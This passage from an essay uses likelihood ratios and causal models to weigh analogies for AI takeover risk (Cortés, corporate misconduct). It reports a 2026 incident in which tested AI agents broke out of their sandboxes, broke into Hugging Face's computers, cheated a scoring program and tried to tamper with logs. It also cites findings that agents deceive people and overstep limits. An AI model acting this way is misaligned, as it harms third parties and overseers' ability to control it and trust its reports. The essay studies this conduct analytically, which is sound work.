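Pr(*A* | *E*)/Pr(*B* | *E*) = Pr(*A*)/Pr(*B*) × Pr(*E* | *A*)/Pr(*E* | *B*)

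The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the observation was under each hypothesis. Suppose someone thinks *A* and *B* are equally likely and that one of them is true. If *E* had a 60 per cent chance under *A* and 6 per cent under *B*, the ratio is 10, and observing *E* raises the probability of *A* from 50 to 91 per cent. If the chances were 30 and 25 per cent, the ratio is 1.2, and the probability of *A* rises only to about 55 per cent.

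Putting numbers on the two chances can expose a careless judgement. In the exchange about aliens, Hanson said that the stars we see are weak evidence against aliens who consume stars, and someone asked him for his likelihood ratio. If such aliens lived within range of our radio signals, we would expect to see stars disappearing. Another reader suggested a 0.99 chance of seeing the stars we see if there are no such aliens nearby, and a 0.01 chance if there are. That ratio of 99 would cut a 50 per cent belief in such aliens nearby to 1 per cent, so the evidence would be strong.

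A recent event shows what happens when nobody states the chances beforehand. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days afterwards, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One investigator, Ajeya Cotra, had previously compared AI training with raising a chimpanzee.

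Another investigator, Greenblatt (2026), summarised the findings in a post with the same title. About 1,200 agents were working in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) but communicated through an unauthorised channel. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept the cheating, and also tried to tamper with the logs.

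People can fit this to almost any analogy. Someone who favours Cortés can say that the agents disobeyed their instructions, joined forces and invaded a place where they had no right to be. Someone who favours corporations can point to the American bank Wells Fargo, where staff under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. Regulators fined the bank in 2016, but it never tried to take over the country. Even the golden retriever fits, since many well-loved dogs steal food when their owners leave the room.

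Kokotajlo's essay on the conquests and Grace's on corporations gave no probability for an event like this. If supporters of each analogy chose one now, both sides would probably choose a fairly high figure, and the ratio of the two would be close to 1. The incident therefore does little to decide between the analogies. It is still important evidence about AI agents. For example, it refutes the claim that agents in separate sandboxes can't work together without permission.

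Observations of AI agents had been a better guide than either analogy. In its progress report for June 2026, METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. These findings fit the July incident well, although they are broad and METR didn't give a probability either.

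The two analogies would be easier to tell apart by what agents do after they reach their goal. Staff who cheat to meet a target can stop once they have met it, whereas Cortés used each success to gain more power. Suppose supporters of the Cortés analogy give a 50 per cent chance that agents in the next such incident will keep access they no longer need for their task, and supporters of the corporate analogy give 5 per cent. If the agents keep the access, the likelihood ratio is 10. If they give it up, the ratio is 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and someone who began at 50 per cent should lower the probability of the Cortés hypothesis to about 34 per cent.

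Repeated observations add up in this way only if they are independent. The 1,200 agents exchanged messages, so they don't count as 1,200 independent tests of what an agent will do.

The method fails if an analogy is too vague to give a probability, or if its supporters disown the prediction when it turns out wrong. They can reasonably say they meant the comparison to make only one point, but then they can't claim support from later events unrelated to that point. Tests on today's agents also don't show whether a much more capable system would behave the same way.

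### Replacing the analogy with a causal model

Yudkowsky would mostly reason about causes instead of using analogies. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* argues that when two cases differ in many ways, a similarity between them may well have no bearing on what happens.

He also suggests testing a comparison by removing the labels and listing the events that serve as evidence. In the homework case, a student finished a day or two before each deadline, whatever she had planned, and anyone can see what she will probably do next time. In the case of Hanson's growth eras, the evidence is the doubling times of animal brains and of the farming population, and the conclusion is a doubling time for some future economy. Without the label "growth era", it is much harder to see why the earlier doubling times should help us predict the future one.

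The history of computer chip speeds seems to show that causal reasoning can predict better than a comparison with the past. Individual processors had been getting faster for decades, so extrapolating the trend would have suggested that they would keep getting faster. *Model Combination and Adjustment* says that someone who understood the physics could have expected trouble with heat around 2005, and the trend broke down in 2004.

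One reader suspected hindsight, so a researcher checked the industry's old forecasts. Engineers had identified the main problem, electric current leaking through ever smaller transistors, well in advance, and had warned that progress might stall between 2003 and 2005. But the researcher found nobody who had predicted that it would, and the target speeds in the industry's reports from 2001 to 2005 turned out to be far too high. So even for a device that engineers had built and measured for decades, a good causal model supported a warning more than a firm prediction, and anyone who models a superintelligence has much less information to work with.

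A simple causal model of a takeover might multiply three probabilities:

*P* = *a* × *b* × *c*

*a* is the chance that AI systems acquire aims that conflict with ours, *b* is the chance that such systems then get an opportunity to act on those aims, and *c* is the chance that they succeed if they try. With values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, *P* is 6 per cent. With 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, it is about 34 per cent, more than five times as high. Neither set of values is absurd.

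Estimating the numbers also requires analogies, because nobody has built the system being modeled. People might base *a* on experiments with today's AI models, *b* on the history of computer security, and *c* on wars or chess. The model's structure can be wrong too, for example if people give up control voluntarily and the system never tries to seize it.

Even so, dividing the problem helps, because each source then has to resemble AI only in the step it is used for. Records of how quickly companies notice intruders are a better guide to *b* than the history of the Aztecs is. A critic who rejects chess as a guide to *c* can replace it without starting again.

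Archaeologists have long had to work with imperfect analogies, since they can't watch the people they study. The philosopher of archaeology Alison Wylie has argued that a moderately good analogy becomes stronger when independent evidence supports it. For example, if the marks on Moche pots showed who owned them, as similar marks do in Peru today, pots that the Moche fired together should often carry different marks. Archaeologists could check this by excavating, without relying on the habits of modern potters.

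The comparison with bank staff who cheat to meet their targets is a moderate analogy of this kind. METR's June findings and the July break-in support the same narrow conclusion, that AI agents will sometimes break rules to get a good score, and neither depends on how bank staff behave. The comparison with Cortés needs similar support for a much larger claim, that AI systems would use what they gained to take lasting control.
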